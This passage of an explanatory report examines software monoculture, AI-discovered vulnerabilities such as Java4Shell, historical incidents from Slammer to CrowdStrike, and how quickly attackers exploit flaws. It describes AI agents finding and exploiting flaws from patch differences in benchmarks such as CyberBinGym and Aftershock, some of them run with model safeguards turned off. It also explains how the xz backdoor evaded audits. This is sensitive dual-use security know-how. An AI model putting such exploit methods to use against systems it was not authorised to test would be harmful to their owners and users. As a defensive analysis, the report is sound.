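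Other differences are more lasting. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the old OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts and GPT-5.4 missed it every time. In such cases, repeating the search with the same model is unlikely to help, but trying another model might.

The security firm SRLabs found similar variety in a test with four models, described in *Beyond Fable*. Together, the models reported 53 categories of flaw, but only two appeared in every model's results. This is weaker evidence than Echo's, because SRLabs hadn't confirmed that the flaws it counted were real and one model searched only one of the two codebases.

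Using several models is cheap. Echo's searches cost about $303 with Mythos, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 still found confirmed issues that Mythos missed, so a defender who uses only Mythos could overlook a flaw that an attacker finds with the cheaper model.

Flaws that all current models tend to miss are the harder problem. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) found that models were good at recognising familiar dangers, such as SQL injection and passwords written into the code. They were weaker on missing resource limits, insecure connections and repeated cases of path traversal, in which an attacker tricks a program into opening files it shouldn't. Snyk sells the scanner used as the reference in this test, so it has an interest in showing that models need such a tool as well.

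*Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026) supports the same point with a different method. Symbolic execution treats a program's inputs as unknowns and solves for the values that lead down each path in the code. After an AI agent prepared 11 web applications for this analysis, symbolic execution found 221 reproducible bugs. When the same model searched for bugs directly, it found 1,824 but missed a third of the 221. Most of the bugs it missed involved unusual input values, similar to those on which AI-written programs tended to fail together.

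People can also catch some of the flaws that AI misses. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), security testers with access to AI made 104 distinct findings. Testers without it made 62, including 46 that the AI-assisted group also made. Of the 16 that only the unaided group made, ten were high severity and one was critical. Two unaided groups would also have differed by chance, so AI may not have caused all of these misses. But a company that replaced its human testers with a model would risk missing some serious flaws.

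A shared blind spot can leave different flaws in different codebases. Two programs might each lack a resource limit, but in different places that need different exploits. The greater danger is that a new model learns to recognise the problem and attackers use that model on many codebases in the same few weeks. The codebases would then fail at about the same time even though they share no code. GPT-6 Cyber's results on Linux show how much one new model can find in a single codebase, but nobody has published the same comparison across many codebases.

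### How often did people find the same flaw before AI?

Human researchers have found the same flaws often enough to matter. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) examined 25,358 security reports for Chromium and 6,066 for Firefox, most of them from the decade before 2022. They counted a rediscovery when a different person reported a flaw already in the tracker. In the stable releases most people use, this happened to 8.6% of Chromium's flaws and 9.3% of Firefox's.

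These rates probably understate how often two people could have found the same flaw, because patching a flaw ends the chance to find it again. Chromium took an average of 81 days to fix flaws in stable releases, and Firefox took 74. An earlier study of Microsoft's security bulletins found a rate of about 7.7%, but it included only 14 rediscovered flaws.

Rediscoveries were most common in the first few days after a report and then became much rarer. Atefi and colleagues concluded that a limited number of flaws are quick to find, while others can stay hidden for years. AI has probably increased that number. The kernel developers' experience of receiving several reports on one day also suggests that more people now find the same flaws at the same time.

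This affects secrecy as well as workload. If another person has only a 9% chance of finding a flaw before the software's maker fixes it, keeping the report private usually protects users. The kernel developers' experience suggests the chance is now much higher for flaws found with AI, which supports Anthropic's decision to shorten its disclosure deadline.

Frequent rediscovery also helps defenders, because when attackers and defenders find the same flaws, each repair removes one that an attacker could have used. If their searches hardly overlapped, defenders could make hundreds of repairs and still leave most of the flaws attackers find unfixed. Low overlap between models therefore makes audits more varied, but it also makes a single audit less likely to keep attackers out.

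### Making copies of one program differ

A popular codebase can have some variety even without competitors. The automated diversity that Birman and Schneider recommended usually provides this variety by randomising where a program's code and data are in memory.

An exploit that depends on one of 256 equally likely positions will work on about one machine in 256. A worm that reached a million machines would take over about 3,900 and probably crash the rest.

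Attackers can get around this protection. If a program restarts in the same position after each crash, an attacker can keep guessing and will succeed within 256 tries. Another flaw may leak a memory address, and because the system usually moves a whole library as one block, that one address can be enough to work out where the rest of the library is.

Automatically varied builds make this harder. A compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program a computer can run, can shuffle the order of functions and variables and add unused space between them. Each customer then receives a program that does the same job but has a different internal layout, so an attacker who obtains an address from one copy learns little about the layout of another. But the maker has to test and support many variants, and users can't confirm that they have a genuine copy by comparing it with everyone else's.

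Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, proposed in 2026 that software should vary itself. Language models could in principle take this further than a compiler by rewriting parts of a program for each user. But the variety may be limited. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs from the same model were much more alike than programs from different models, and that the variety was mostly on the surface. Surface differences can break an exploit that depends on memory layout, but they won't remove a mistake in the program's logic. Each rewrite could also introduce flaws that no other user would discover.

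Shuffling doesn't help when an attack uses the program exactly as its developers wrote it. SQL injection works on every copy, wherever its code is in memory, and a missing permission check lets the wrong person in on every machine. A weak encryption method or a mistake in a shared standard also affects every copy. If someone adds malicious code to the source, the compiler will build it into every variant.

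## What do attacks through widely shared software show?

In 2024 somebody did add malicious code to a widely shared program. It was xz, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. An attacker using the name Jia Tan made useful contributions for more than two years, became a maintainer, and then hid a backdoor (a secret way into a system) in two releases. This is one of six well-known cases in which a single flaw or attack threatened a very large number of systems:

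| Case | What the systems shared | Who maintained it | Was there a fix before the attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | Microsoft's SQL Server database | Microsoft | Yes, for six months |
| Heartbleed, 2014 | OpenSSL, an encryption library | A small team with one full-time developer | Probably, by about a day |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Windows and a Ukrainian tax program | Microsoft and a small Ukrainian company | For the Windows flaw, yes, for three months |
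| Log4Shell, 2021 | Log4j, a Java library that keeps records of what a program does | Volunteers | No, attacks began days earlier |
| xz, 2024 | The xz compression library | One volunteer, later joined by the attacker | No, but older versions were safe |
| Java4Shell, 2026 | OpenJDK, the software that runs most Java programs | Oracle and other large companies | Yes, as far as anyone knows |

A system is exposed if an attacker could use the flaw against it, but it is harmed only if an attacker does so. Slammer infected nearly every exposed machine within minutes, but most of the systems exposed to Heartbleed and Log4Shell probably were not harmed.

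### Slammer and NotPetya

The Slammer worm appeared on 25 January 2003. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that it infected at least 75,000 machines. The number doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Geer and colleagues named it as an example of cascade failure and wrote that Slammer and an earlier worm, Nimda, had attacked millions of Windows computers. However, Slammer could infect only the small share of Windows computers that ran SQL Server or a product containing it.

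Slammer did its damage by flooding networks with copies of itself, which stopped thousands of Bank of America's cash machines, delayed flights and disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle. It didn't steal or delete anything, and recovery was quick because restarting a machine removed the worm and the patch kept it out. The consultancy mi2g estimated that lost productivity in the first five days cost between $950 million and $1.2 billion.

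NotPetya did far more lasting damage. In June 2017, attackers whom Western governments identified as Russian military intelligence hijacked the updates of M.E.Doc, a program many Ukrainian companies used to file taxes. The false update installed NotPetya, which scrambled a computer's disk beyond repair. NotPetya spread within company networks through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March. It also stole passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to others, so one unpatched computer could endanger many patched ones.

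After the NotPetya attack, the shipping company Maersk had to spend ten days reinstalling 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. Greenberg (2018), in *The Untold Story of NotPetya*, reports that Maersk had lost every copy of the directory that controlled access to its network except one in Ghana, which survived because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack.

Greenberg also reports a White House assessment that NotPetya cost more than $10 billion worldwide. This is the most widely quoted figure, but the government never published its calculation. Greenberg lists losses at six large companies, including Merck, FedEx and Maersk, that total about $2.3 billion. Nobody has itemised the remaining losses, which make up most of the $10 billion.

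### Heartbleed, Log4Shell and xz

The Heartbleed flaw let anyone on the internet read small pieces of a server's memory, which could contain passwords or encryption keys. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Li and colleagues, 2014) estimated that between 24% and 55% of popular websites with encrypted connections had the flaw when it became public. The researchers found no attacks from before that date in the recorded network traffic they examined.

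Some organisations did lose data. Canada's tax agency lost the social insurance numbers of about 900 people. An American hospital chain lost the records of 4.5 million patients in a break-in that a security firm traced to Heartbleed. In a rough early guess, the magazine eWeek suggested $500 million as a starting point for the total cost. The harm could be larger, because an attack usually left no trace in a server's ordinary logs.

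Repair was also incomplete. An attacker might already have copied a site's encryption key, so the site's owner had to replace the key's certificate as well as install the patch. Durumeric and colleagues found that only about 10% of sites known to have been vulnerable replaced their certificates within a month.

Log4Shell was more dangerous to any one system because it could let an attacker take control of a server. A "vast number" of organisations were exposed within hours, according to *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from an Active Network Telescope* (2026). Google counted more than 17,000 packages that depended on Log4j, the faulty component, or about 4% of the main public collection of Java software. Most depended on it only indirectly, through another library.

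Attempts to use the flaw were also common. Shadowserver's *Log4j Scanning and CVE-2021-44228 Exploitation* (2021) reports that the non-profit's decoy servers recorded 69,505 events from 2,121 internet addresses in less than a week. However, a count of attempts is a poor measure of harm, because researchers and security companies also test other people's servers. A single commercial scanning service made 61% of the Log4Shell attempts that the security company GreyNoise recorded over one period in 2026 (GreyNoise's *Weekly Intel OnePager 082426* (2026)). But GreyNoise has also listed Log4Shell among old flaws that attackers were still actively using.

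When the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board investigated Log4Shell in 2022, it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that used the flaw. It concluded that attackers had used Log4Shell less than many experts expected, but warned that vulnerable copies of Log4j would remain in use for a decade or longer. Nobody has a reliable figure for the total loss, but repairs took a lot of work even where no attack occurred. One US government department reported spending 33,000 hours on its response, about as much as 16 people work in a year.

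The xz backdoor did no confirmed damage. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was testing a database in March 2024 when he noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and found the backdoor. The affected releases were only about a month old and had reached mostly test versions of Linux systems such as Debian and Fedora. Users could protect themselves by going back to an older release. If Freund had missed it, the backdoor would probably have reached the stable versions that companies run on their servers, and its makers would have had a way into a large share of them.

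### What has happened since Java4Shell?

On 17 November 2026 the security company Calif published a flaw in OpenJDK that it called Java4Shell. *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif's researcher Quang Luong found the flaw in an hour and had a working exploit two hours later, for a total of less than $200 in tokens. *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Luong used OpenAI's Codex and that AI agents wrote most of Calif's later exploits with almost no help.

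Calif reported only the search that succeeded. If the company had spent hundreds of hours on searches that found nothing, the average cost of such a discovery would be much higher, but most criminal groups could still afford it.

The flaw lets malformed data damage a program's memory. This can crash the program or, with much more work, let an attacker take control of the server. Calif's *Java4Shell* (2026) says Java powers 90% of Fortune 500 companies. Calif showed that it could take over several widely used products, including Keycloak, which handles logins for other systems. In *How Java4shell Cybersecurity Bug Threatens Organizations* (Silverman, 2026), a technology executive said an attack could disrupt bank transactions, hospital systems and public services.

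But the 90% figure counts companies that use Java, not systems that have the flaw. The flaw affects Java 17 and later versions, and only on certain recent Intel and AMD processors. Standard copies of Java 8 and 11, which many older systems run, don't have it, and neither do servers with ARM processors. An exposed program must also accept the right kind of data from outside. There is no universal exploit, so an attacker has to adapt the method to each product. Condon (2026), in *Java4Shell CVE-2026-114938*, described the flaw as "high prevalence, high drama, and comparatively low exploitability", though she expected attackers to find ways into some applications. Calif rated its severity 9.2 out of 10, while Oracle, using an older version of the scale, rated it 8.1.

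The evidence so far supports Condon. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* that attackers began probing for the flaw within two days, but that nobody had confirmed a successful attack by 19 November. The most recent account, from 30 November, is *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026) by CrowdSec, which sells protection against attacks and collects reports from its users' systems. From 25 to 29 November, about 16,000 of these systems were running its improved detection rule, and together they reported one suspicious request, from an address that CrowdSec considers safe. As of 27 November, CISA had not added the flaw to its list of flaws known to be used in attacks.

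A skilled intruder could avoid detection for more than two weeks. Calif is also withholding its methods for specific products until users have had time to upgrade, so attackers may still be working out their own.

Oracle and the OpenJDK project released patches on the day of the announcement, but it isn't clear how many exposed systems have installed them. As with curl, many products include their own copy of Java, so each copy has to be replaced. Foojay's *Java4Shell* (2026) explains that a company has to find out which version of Java each system runs, whether that version contains the faulty code, whether the processor uses it, and whether an outsider can send data to it. Common scanning tools check only the first one or two of these. The patch was also one of four Java updates in 29 days, according to Foojay's *What Java4Shell Teaches About Patching Java at AI Speed* (2026).

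### Would more variety have limited the harm?

With more variety in database software, Slammer would have infected fewer machines, but no one would have had time to respond. The worm tried internet addresses at random. If half as many machines had run SQL Server, each copy would have found victims half as often, and the number of infections would have doubled about every 17 seconds instead of every 8.5. The worm would still have reached most of its victims within minutes.

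Slammer also shows how low the herd-immunity threshold can be. Only about one internet address in 50,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine, but each copy of the worm could try thousands of addresses a second, so it found them easily. In March 2004 another worm, Witty, attacked security products from a single company. It infected about 12,000 machines, nearly all the vulnerable ones, within 45 minutes and then slowly destroyed the data on their disks. A product with a tiny market share can therefore fail completely, but the variety of software on other machines limited the damage to those 12,000.

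Variety helped more against Heartbleed. Websites that ran on Microsoft's server software, or on an older version of OpenSSL, didn't have the flaw. Durumeric and colleagues' highest estimate of exposure implies that at least 45% of popular encrypted sites escaped it. Heartbleed also led some users away from the dominant codebase. The OpenBSD project made its own version of OpenSSL, called LibreSSL, and Google made BoringSSL. Both began as copies of OpenSSL, so they inherited many of its remaining flaws, but their developers removed large amounts of old code. AI-driven pressure is supposed to move users the other way, but a security scare can push large users out of a monoculture if they have the staff to maintain an alternative.

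In the NotPetya attack, the shared tax program mattered as much as Windows. A Ukrainian company that used different tax software wouldn't have received the false update, though it could still have been infected through a business partner's network. Inside Maersk, a second operating system might have kept some offices working. But deliberately keeping a copy of the company's directory offline would have served the same purpose as the copy that survived by luck in Ghana, and would have cost much less than running two operating systems.

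Programs that used a different logging library escaped Log4Shell. Variety would have been fairly easy to achieve here, since several free alternatives existed and logging is simpler than encryption or running a database. However, most affected developers had inherited Log4j from another library and might not have known they had a choice.

Java4Shell is a good example of false variety. Amazon, Microsoft, Red Hat, SAP and others each offer their own distribution of Java, and Condon lists ten distributions with the flaw. Splitting servers among all ten would have given a company no protection. The differences that did help, in processors and in versions of Java, came about mostly because of price, speed or delay.

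A company that uses several programming languages is unlikely to lose everything to one attack, but it has more flaws to respond to. Calif had announced serious flaws in PHP, another widely used language, in October, and CrowdSec notes that researchers announced one in Ruby in the same week as Java4Shell. A company that used PHP, Ruby and Java therefore had three emergencies in about a month. Emergencies can bunch together like this when people point the same AI models at many codebases.

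In the xz case, the number of projects may matter more than the variety of code. The backdoor depended on how some Linux systems connected xz to their remote-login software, so systems that did this differently were safe. But an attacker needs to find only one tired maintainer. Lasse Collin had maintained xz alone for years as an unpaid hobby, and he had written publicly about his limited time and his mental health before he accepted help. If software used twice as many small libraries, attackers would have roughly twice as many maintainers like him to approach.

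### Would AI audits have found the flaws first?

Microsoft had already found and patched the flaw that Slammer used, so an earlier search wouldn't have helped the companies that still hadn't installed the patch six months later. NotPetya also used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched, but the US National Security Agency had known about that flaw for years and kept it secret for its own use, until somebody stole and published the agency's tools. An AI audit at Microsoft might have found the flaw during those years and given companies more time to patch, but it wouldn't have protected M.E.Doc's updates or stopped NotPetya from using stolen passwords.

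The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL is the best argument for well-funded auditing. The software protected a large part of the world's online payments but received only about $2,000 a year in donations. The flaw was a missing check on the length of a message, and it was in released versions for two years. Google's Neel Mehta and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it separately at about the same time, which suggests that it wasn't especially hard to find once somebody looked. Afterwards the Linux Foundation persuaded technology companies to pledge $3.9 million over three years for neglected projects. AI models are good at finding this kind of mistake. In January 2026, Aisle's system found all 12 vulnerabilities that OpenSSL disclosed in one release.

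Log4Shell had also been in the code for years, since 2013, and volunteers maintained Log4j. An AI audit would probably have found it, because models are good at spotting where a program treats a stranger's text as an instruction. But the maintainers would have had to agree that it was a flaw. Log4j was working as designed, through a feature that a user had requested.

These guesses are hard to test. A researcher could give today's models the old code for OpenSSL or Log4j, but their training data includes hundreds of articles about what was wrong with it. If a model found the flaw, that would show very little about whether it could have done so before anyone knew about it.

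Java4Shell avoids this problem, because a model helped find it before it was publicly known. It is less encouraging about whether wealthy owners find and fix flaws quickly. Some of the world's richest software companies support OpenJDK, yet the faulty code had been in Java 17 since January 2023, according to GreyNoise's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938) Activity 2026* (2026). On 9 June 2026, a user publicly reported unexplained crashes that CrowdSec attributes to the same bug. Another developer traced the cause on 8 September, and Calif reported it to Oracle as a security flaw on 24 October. The patch came 161 days after the first report of crashes.

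The program's popularity helped in one way, because with fewer users it might not have crashed where anyone would notice and report it. But more than four months passed before anyone told Oracle that the bug was dangerous, and a careful attacker could have read the same public reports. The owners could clearly have afforded a $200 search, but that didn't guarantee an early discovery, because somebody still had to look at that particular piece of code.

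The xz backdoor would have been the hardest for an AI audit to detect. The attacker hid most of it in files that looked like damaged test data, and put the instructions that activated it in the packages users downloaded but not in the public source code. An AI model that read just the source would have found little that looked suspicious, though one that compared the packages with the source might have detected the difference.

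A bigger budget for xz might not have helped either, because the attacker was one of the people who would have spent it. In 2023 Jia Tan persuaded Google to turn off a feature of its free testing service for open-source projects when the service tested xz, possibly to keep it from detecting the backdoor later. An audit can catch a dishonest maintainer only if someone else controls the audit and reads the results.

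### What do the famous cases leave out?

People remember these cases because the software was popular. A flaw in a program with 500 users gets little attention, even if attackers compromise all 500. If a dominant product causes one $1 billion disaster in ten years, the news spreads widely. If its small rivals would instead have led to 2,000 separate break-ins costing $1 million each over the same period, the total loss would have been twice as large, but few people would have noticed. A list of famous attacks may therefore overstate the danger of monoculture.

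Alarming names can have a similar effect on flaws that do little damage. Hendrix and Faler counted 25 names for the flood of AI-discovered flaws, including "Vulnpocalypse" and "Patchmageddon". A CISA official recalled someone asking to "kill" the first name because it wasn't accurate.

Newer figures again show attacks growing more slowly than the number of published flaws. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that published vulnerabilities rose 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's list of flaws used in attacks rose 37%, according to Talos, Cisco's security research unit. Dontje (2026), in *There's only so much code*, writes that Microsoft's monthly release covered 975 vulnerabilities in September and 1,415 in October, compared with an average of about 100 before June. Attackers had used three of the September flaws and one of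 the October flaws when Talos counted. They may have used more since, but looking only at Slammer and NotPetya would give a very misleading idea of what usually happens.

A better test would compare organisations that used a shared product with similar ones that didn't. Few studies do this, and none of the studies below measures the effect of monoculture directly.

*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2021) compares the customers of companies that NotPetya hit with similar firms whose suppliers were not hit. The customers' profits fell relative to the comparison group, and their combined losses were about four times those of the companies hit directly. These customer losses may account for some of the damage missing from Greenberg's list. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more. The study is good evidence that harm spreads well beyond the infected machines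 and that a choice of suppliers limits it, but it concerns variety among suppliers rather than among codebases.

Three weeks after Heartbleed became public, Durumeric and colleagues tested whether notifying operators would speed up recovery. They emailed the operators of some servers that were still vulnerable and waited before emailing the rest. About 40% of the first group patched their servers, compared with 27% of those who hadn't yet received an email. Even after weeks of headlines, many operators evidently didn't know their servers were vulnerable or hadn't acted, and a simple email got some of them to patch.

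The insurer Coalition's *2024 Cyber Claims Report* found that clients with one type of Cisco firewall reachable from the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim in 2023 as clients without one. Firms with these firewalls may differ in other ways, such as size, so the firewall may not explain the whole gap. The comparison also measures how often individual firms suffer a loss, which is closer to p than to the chance of many firms failing at once.

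Java4Shell could provide a fairer comparison if attackers begin to use it widely. Companies usually choose between ARM and Intel or AMD servers for price and performance, not because of a flaw nobody knew about. Researchers could therefore compare otherwise similar companies that run recent versions of Java on the two kinds of processor. If the exposed group had many more break-ins or much longer outages in the following months, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of the harm from the shared flaw. A finding that the groups did about equally well would deserve as much attention as the original announcement.

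## Does faster patching create a shared risk of its own?

Companies had six months to install the patch that would have stopped the Slammer worm. AI gives them much less time, because attackers can use a model to work out from a patch what was wrong with the old version. Installing every patch immediately leaves attackers less time, but a patch can contain a mistake too. If millions of machines install a faulty patch within an hour, they may all fail together.

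### How a patch gives away the flaw

Most updates arrive as compiled code, which is processor instructions without the names and comments that help people read a program. An attacker who has the old and new versions can use free tools to list the parts that differ. Suppose the new version rejects any message longer than 256 bytes and the old one didn't. The attacker can then send the old version a longer message to see what happens. Finding a flaw this way used to take an expert days or weeks, partly because an update may change many parts of a program for reasons unrelated to security.

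*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find and exploit flaws in old versions of programs when also given the new versions. Each agent received 100 such pairs of compiled programs from 53 open-source projects, with no source code or description of the flaw. To pass the first test, an agent had to find an input that made the old version fail but not the new one. To pass the second, it had to use a flaw to read a secret file on a server running the old version.

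| Agent | Found the flaw | Built a working exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% |

Having the patched version to compare helped Codex build exploits. On 20 of the tasks, it built exploits for five programs (25%) with the patched version and two (10%) without it, a difference of only three programs.

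These figures probably overstate the danger to well-protected software. When the researchers added standard protections to the 20 programs that Codex had exploited, it succeeded against only two. They also ran the main tests with the models' safeguards turned off, which an ordinary customer can't do.

When a patch is slow to arrive, attackers can use the published fix to work out how to exploit the flaw. Android phones face this risk because they use the Linux kernel, whose developers publish each fix long before most phones receive it. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) gave publicly available models the Linux fixes for 152 flaws and asked them to attack Android from an ordinary app. The models triggered 38 of the flaws and built working exploits for 17. A successful exploit took a median of 14.3 hours of an agent's work and cost a median of $321, not counting the money spent on failures.

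For the 17 flaws with exploits, the fixes that reached Google's Pixel phones during the study took a median of 181 days. Only three of the 17 flaws appeared in Android's security bulletins, so phone makers may not have known which Linux fixes were urgent. An attacker would still have to persuade people to install a malicious app, which makes these flaws less dangerous than one a worm could use.

### How quickly do attackers use new flaws?

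The best-known figures suggest that defenders have no time left to patch before attacks begin. The Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, in *LLMs and the kernel security process*, puts the mean time to exploit at 63 days in 2018, 32 in 2020, 5 in 2024 and minus 7 in 2026. The negative figure means that attacks began, on average, seven days before a patch was available.

Kroah-Hartman's slide gives no source, but its numbers match Google's, some of which are for earlier years. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, Google measured 63 days for 2018 and minus 1 for 2024, and estimated minus 7 for 2025. The 2025 estimate therefore predates Mythos Preview. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that Google's security consultants don't consider 2025 a year when AI directly caused breaches, so AI probably doesn't explain most of the fall.

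CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* describes how Google's consultants reached their average of five days for 2023. They studied 138 flaws that attackers had exploited and left out the many thousands that nobody had. They estimated some dates because victims often don't reveal when an attack began, or give only the month or quarter.

About 70% of the 138 flaws were zero-days, which can pull the average down a long way. If attackers exploit two flaws 95 days before the patch and eight flaws 15 days after it, the average is minus 7 days, even though eight of the ten patches arrived in time to help. Installing patches faster cannot prevent attacks that happen before a patch exists.

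Looking only at flaws that attackers first exploited after the patch is more useful for deciding how long to wait. In the 2023 data, attackers exploited 12% of these within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. AI has probably shortened these times since, but even in 2023 a company that waited a month was taking a considerable risk.

Two other sources give very different figures. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, covers 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, including old flaws that attackers had only recently begun to use. Zero Day Clock reports a fall from more than two years to less than two days:

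| Source | What it measures | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Mean time from patch to attack | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025, estimated) |
| Garrity | Median time from CVE publication to known attack | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Zero Day Clock | Mean time from disclosure to attack, without the most extreme values | 2.3 years (2018) | 1.6 days (early 2026) |

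The Zero Day Clock figures are the least reliable. In a blog post also called Zero Day Clock, someone who works on a rival database objects that few people tracked attacks in 2018 and that a CVE's date often isn't the day the flaw became public. Zero Day Clock counted 320 zero-days for 2024, while the rival database had 89. The site also groups flaws by the year in their CVE number. A 2026 flaw that will take three years to exploit can't be in the data yet, so the latest average is bound to look short. The International Monetary Fund nevertheless used this data for a chart in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026).

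Garrity's figures for 2026 are mixed. The median time fell by a third, but the share of flaws that attackers exploited on or before the day of publication fell too, from 28.9% to 23.4%. About 200 new flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in earlier half-years. Attackers may be getting faster, but these figures don't show a sudden collapse in the time available for patching.

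### The CrowdStrike failure

A software supplier's customers all share its update channel, the system that delivers new files to their machines. Airlines, hospitals and banks can receive the same file in the same minute, even if they have no other software supplier in common. NotPetya's makers exploited this by hijacking the updates of a tax program, but a supplier can do similar damage by accident.

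On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices crashed, which was less than 1% of all Windows machines but more than 100 times the number Slammer infected.

CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. New versions of the program go through long tests, including Microsoft's certification. Between versions, the company sends out small files that describe new methods of attack. These files contain data rather than code, and CrowdStrike designed them to go out quickly.

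CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of detection rule that the company introduced in February. The rule had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied values for only 20. The early rules accepted anything in the last field, so Falcon never read its value and the mismatch did no harm. One rule in the July file required a specific value in that field, so Falcon tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list and crashed. The tool that checked files before release missed the error because it was designed as if Falcon would supply all 21 values.

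Falcon ran inside the Windows kernel, so its crash brought down the whole computer. It also loaded early each time the computer started, so many machines crashed again before they could download a corrected file. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, which protected machines that hadn't received it. On many of the others, somebody had to start the computer in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a recovery key, and some companies kept those keys on servers that had crashed too.

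CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) says that many systems were back within hours. By 29 July, ten days after the crash, the number of Windows machines connecting to the company was back to about 99% of its usual level.

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million. Parametrix, which models such losses for insurers, estimated that the failure cost America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of this. The estimate leaves out smaller companies and most of the rest of the world.

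Variety did limit the damage, since Macs, Linux machines and Windows machines with a rival security product kept working. But Falcon's customers included many large organisations that other people depended on, so it could do harm out of proportion to its small share of all Windows machines.

CrowdStrike has since added the missing check on the list's length, along with tests for every field in a rule. It now sends each file to a small group of machines before wider groups, and lets customers decide when to receive it. Microsoft built a way for Windows machines to fetch a repair over the internet when they can't start. It also began working with security companies to move their products out of the kernel.

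Falcon's error was a close relative of Heartbleed, so AI audits could make updates safer as well as more frequent.

### Cloudflare breaks websites while protecting them

Cloudflare's servers stand between websites and their visitors and block many attacks, so the company can protect a site before its owner installs a patch. In early December 2025, it was trying to protect sites from a new flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites. The flaw let strangers run their own code on a server, and TechInformed reports that React's developers gave it the maximum severity score of 10.

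Cloudflare (2025) explains that its engineers began gradually rolling out a change that let their firewall inspect up to 1 megabyte of each message instead of 128 kilobytes. When an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, they turned it off using a different system that sends new settings to every server within seconds. This triggered a bug that had been in the code for years, and many websites began returning errors instead of pages.

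Cloudflare declared an incident three minutes later and restored full service after 25 minutes. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic it handles. Others were unaffected because Cloudflare was partway through replacing the faulty program with one written in Rust, which didn't have the bug. Completing the replacement will remove the bug for everyone, but it will also end the accidental variety that kept some sites online.

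Another rapid change had caused a similar but longer outage on 18 November. Cloudflare had already decided to introduce such changes more gradually, but hadn't finished the work by December. Both large outages came from kinds of change that didn't go through its safe process for releasing software.

### Did patching cause the outages of November 2026?

In one week of November 2026, several large organisations had serious breakdowns. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, give these explanations:

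| Date | Organisation | What happened | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools failed worldwide | In part, a failed server upgrade, which Microsoft traced to a hidden defect in a network fix |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights stopped nationwide for more than four hours | A network malfunction |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments were late | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
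| 17 November | Apple | The App Store and other services failed | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | A classified network went offline | Scheduled maintenance |

United Airlines and Marriott also had problems that week. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them.

The NSA's outage has the clearest connection to AI. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems, including some at the NSA, didn't restart properly after organisations patched October's PHP flaws, which AI had helped to find. The agency mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance". Both accounts could be true, because maintenance often includes installing patches.

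Microsoft said AI hadn't caused its outage. The company had begun installing the network fix over the summer but didn't say what the fix was for. Its statement rules out a mistake by an AI system, but AI could still have found the problem the fix was meant to solve. There is no public evidence that it did.

*Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) describes a news report with a stronger claim. Three anonymous sources said that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that the outages came from attempts to fix weaknesses found by AI. This is weaker evidence than a statement on the record, especially for outages that the affected organizations have explained differently.

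Large organisations often have outages, and after two or three famous ones, reporters look harder for the next. To show that AI-driven patching is making outages more common, researchers would need to count those caused by updates before and after April 2026, and compare each count with the number of updates in that period. Nobody has published such a count. But the concern is reasonable. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former security officials say that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime. Clayton expects more outages as companies and agencies upgrade old systems, according to Slashdot's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades* (2026).

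### How long is it worth waiting?

In a staged rollout, a supplier sends an update to a small share of machines first and to the rest once it has proved safe. This can catch a bad update early, but it leaves most machines open to attack for longer.

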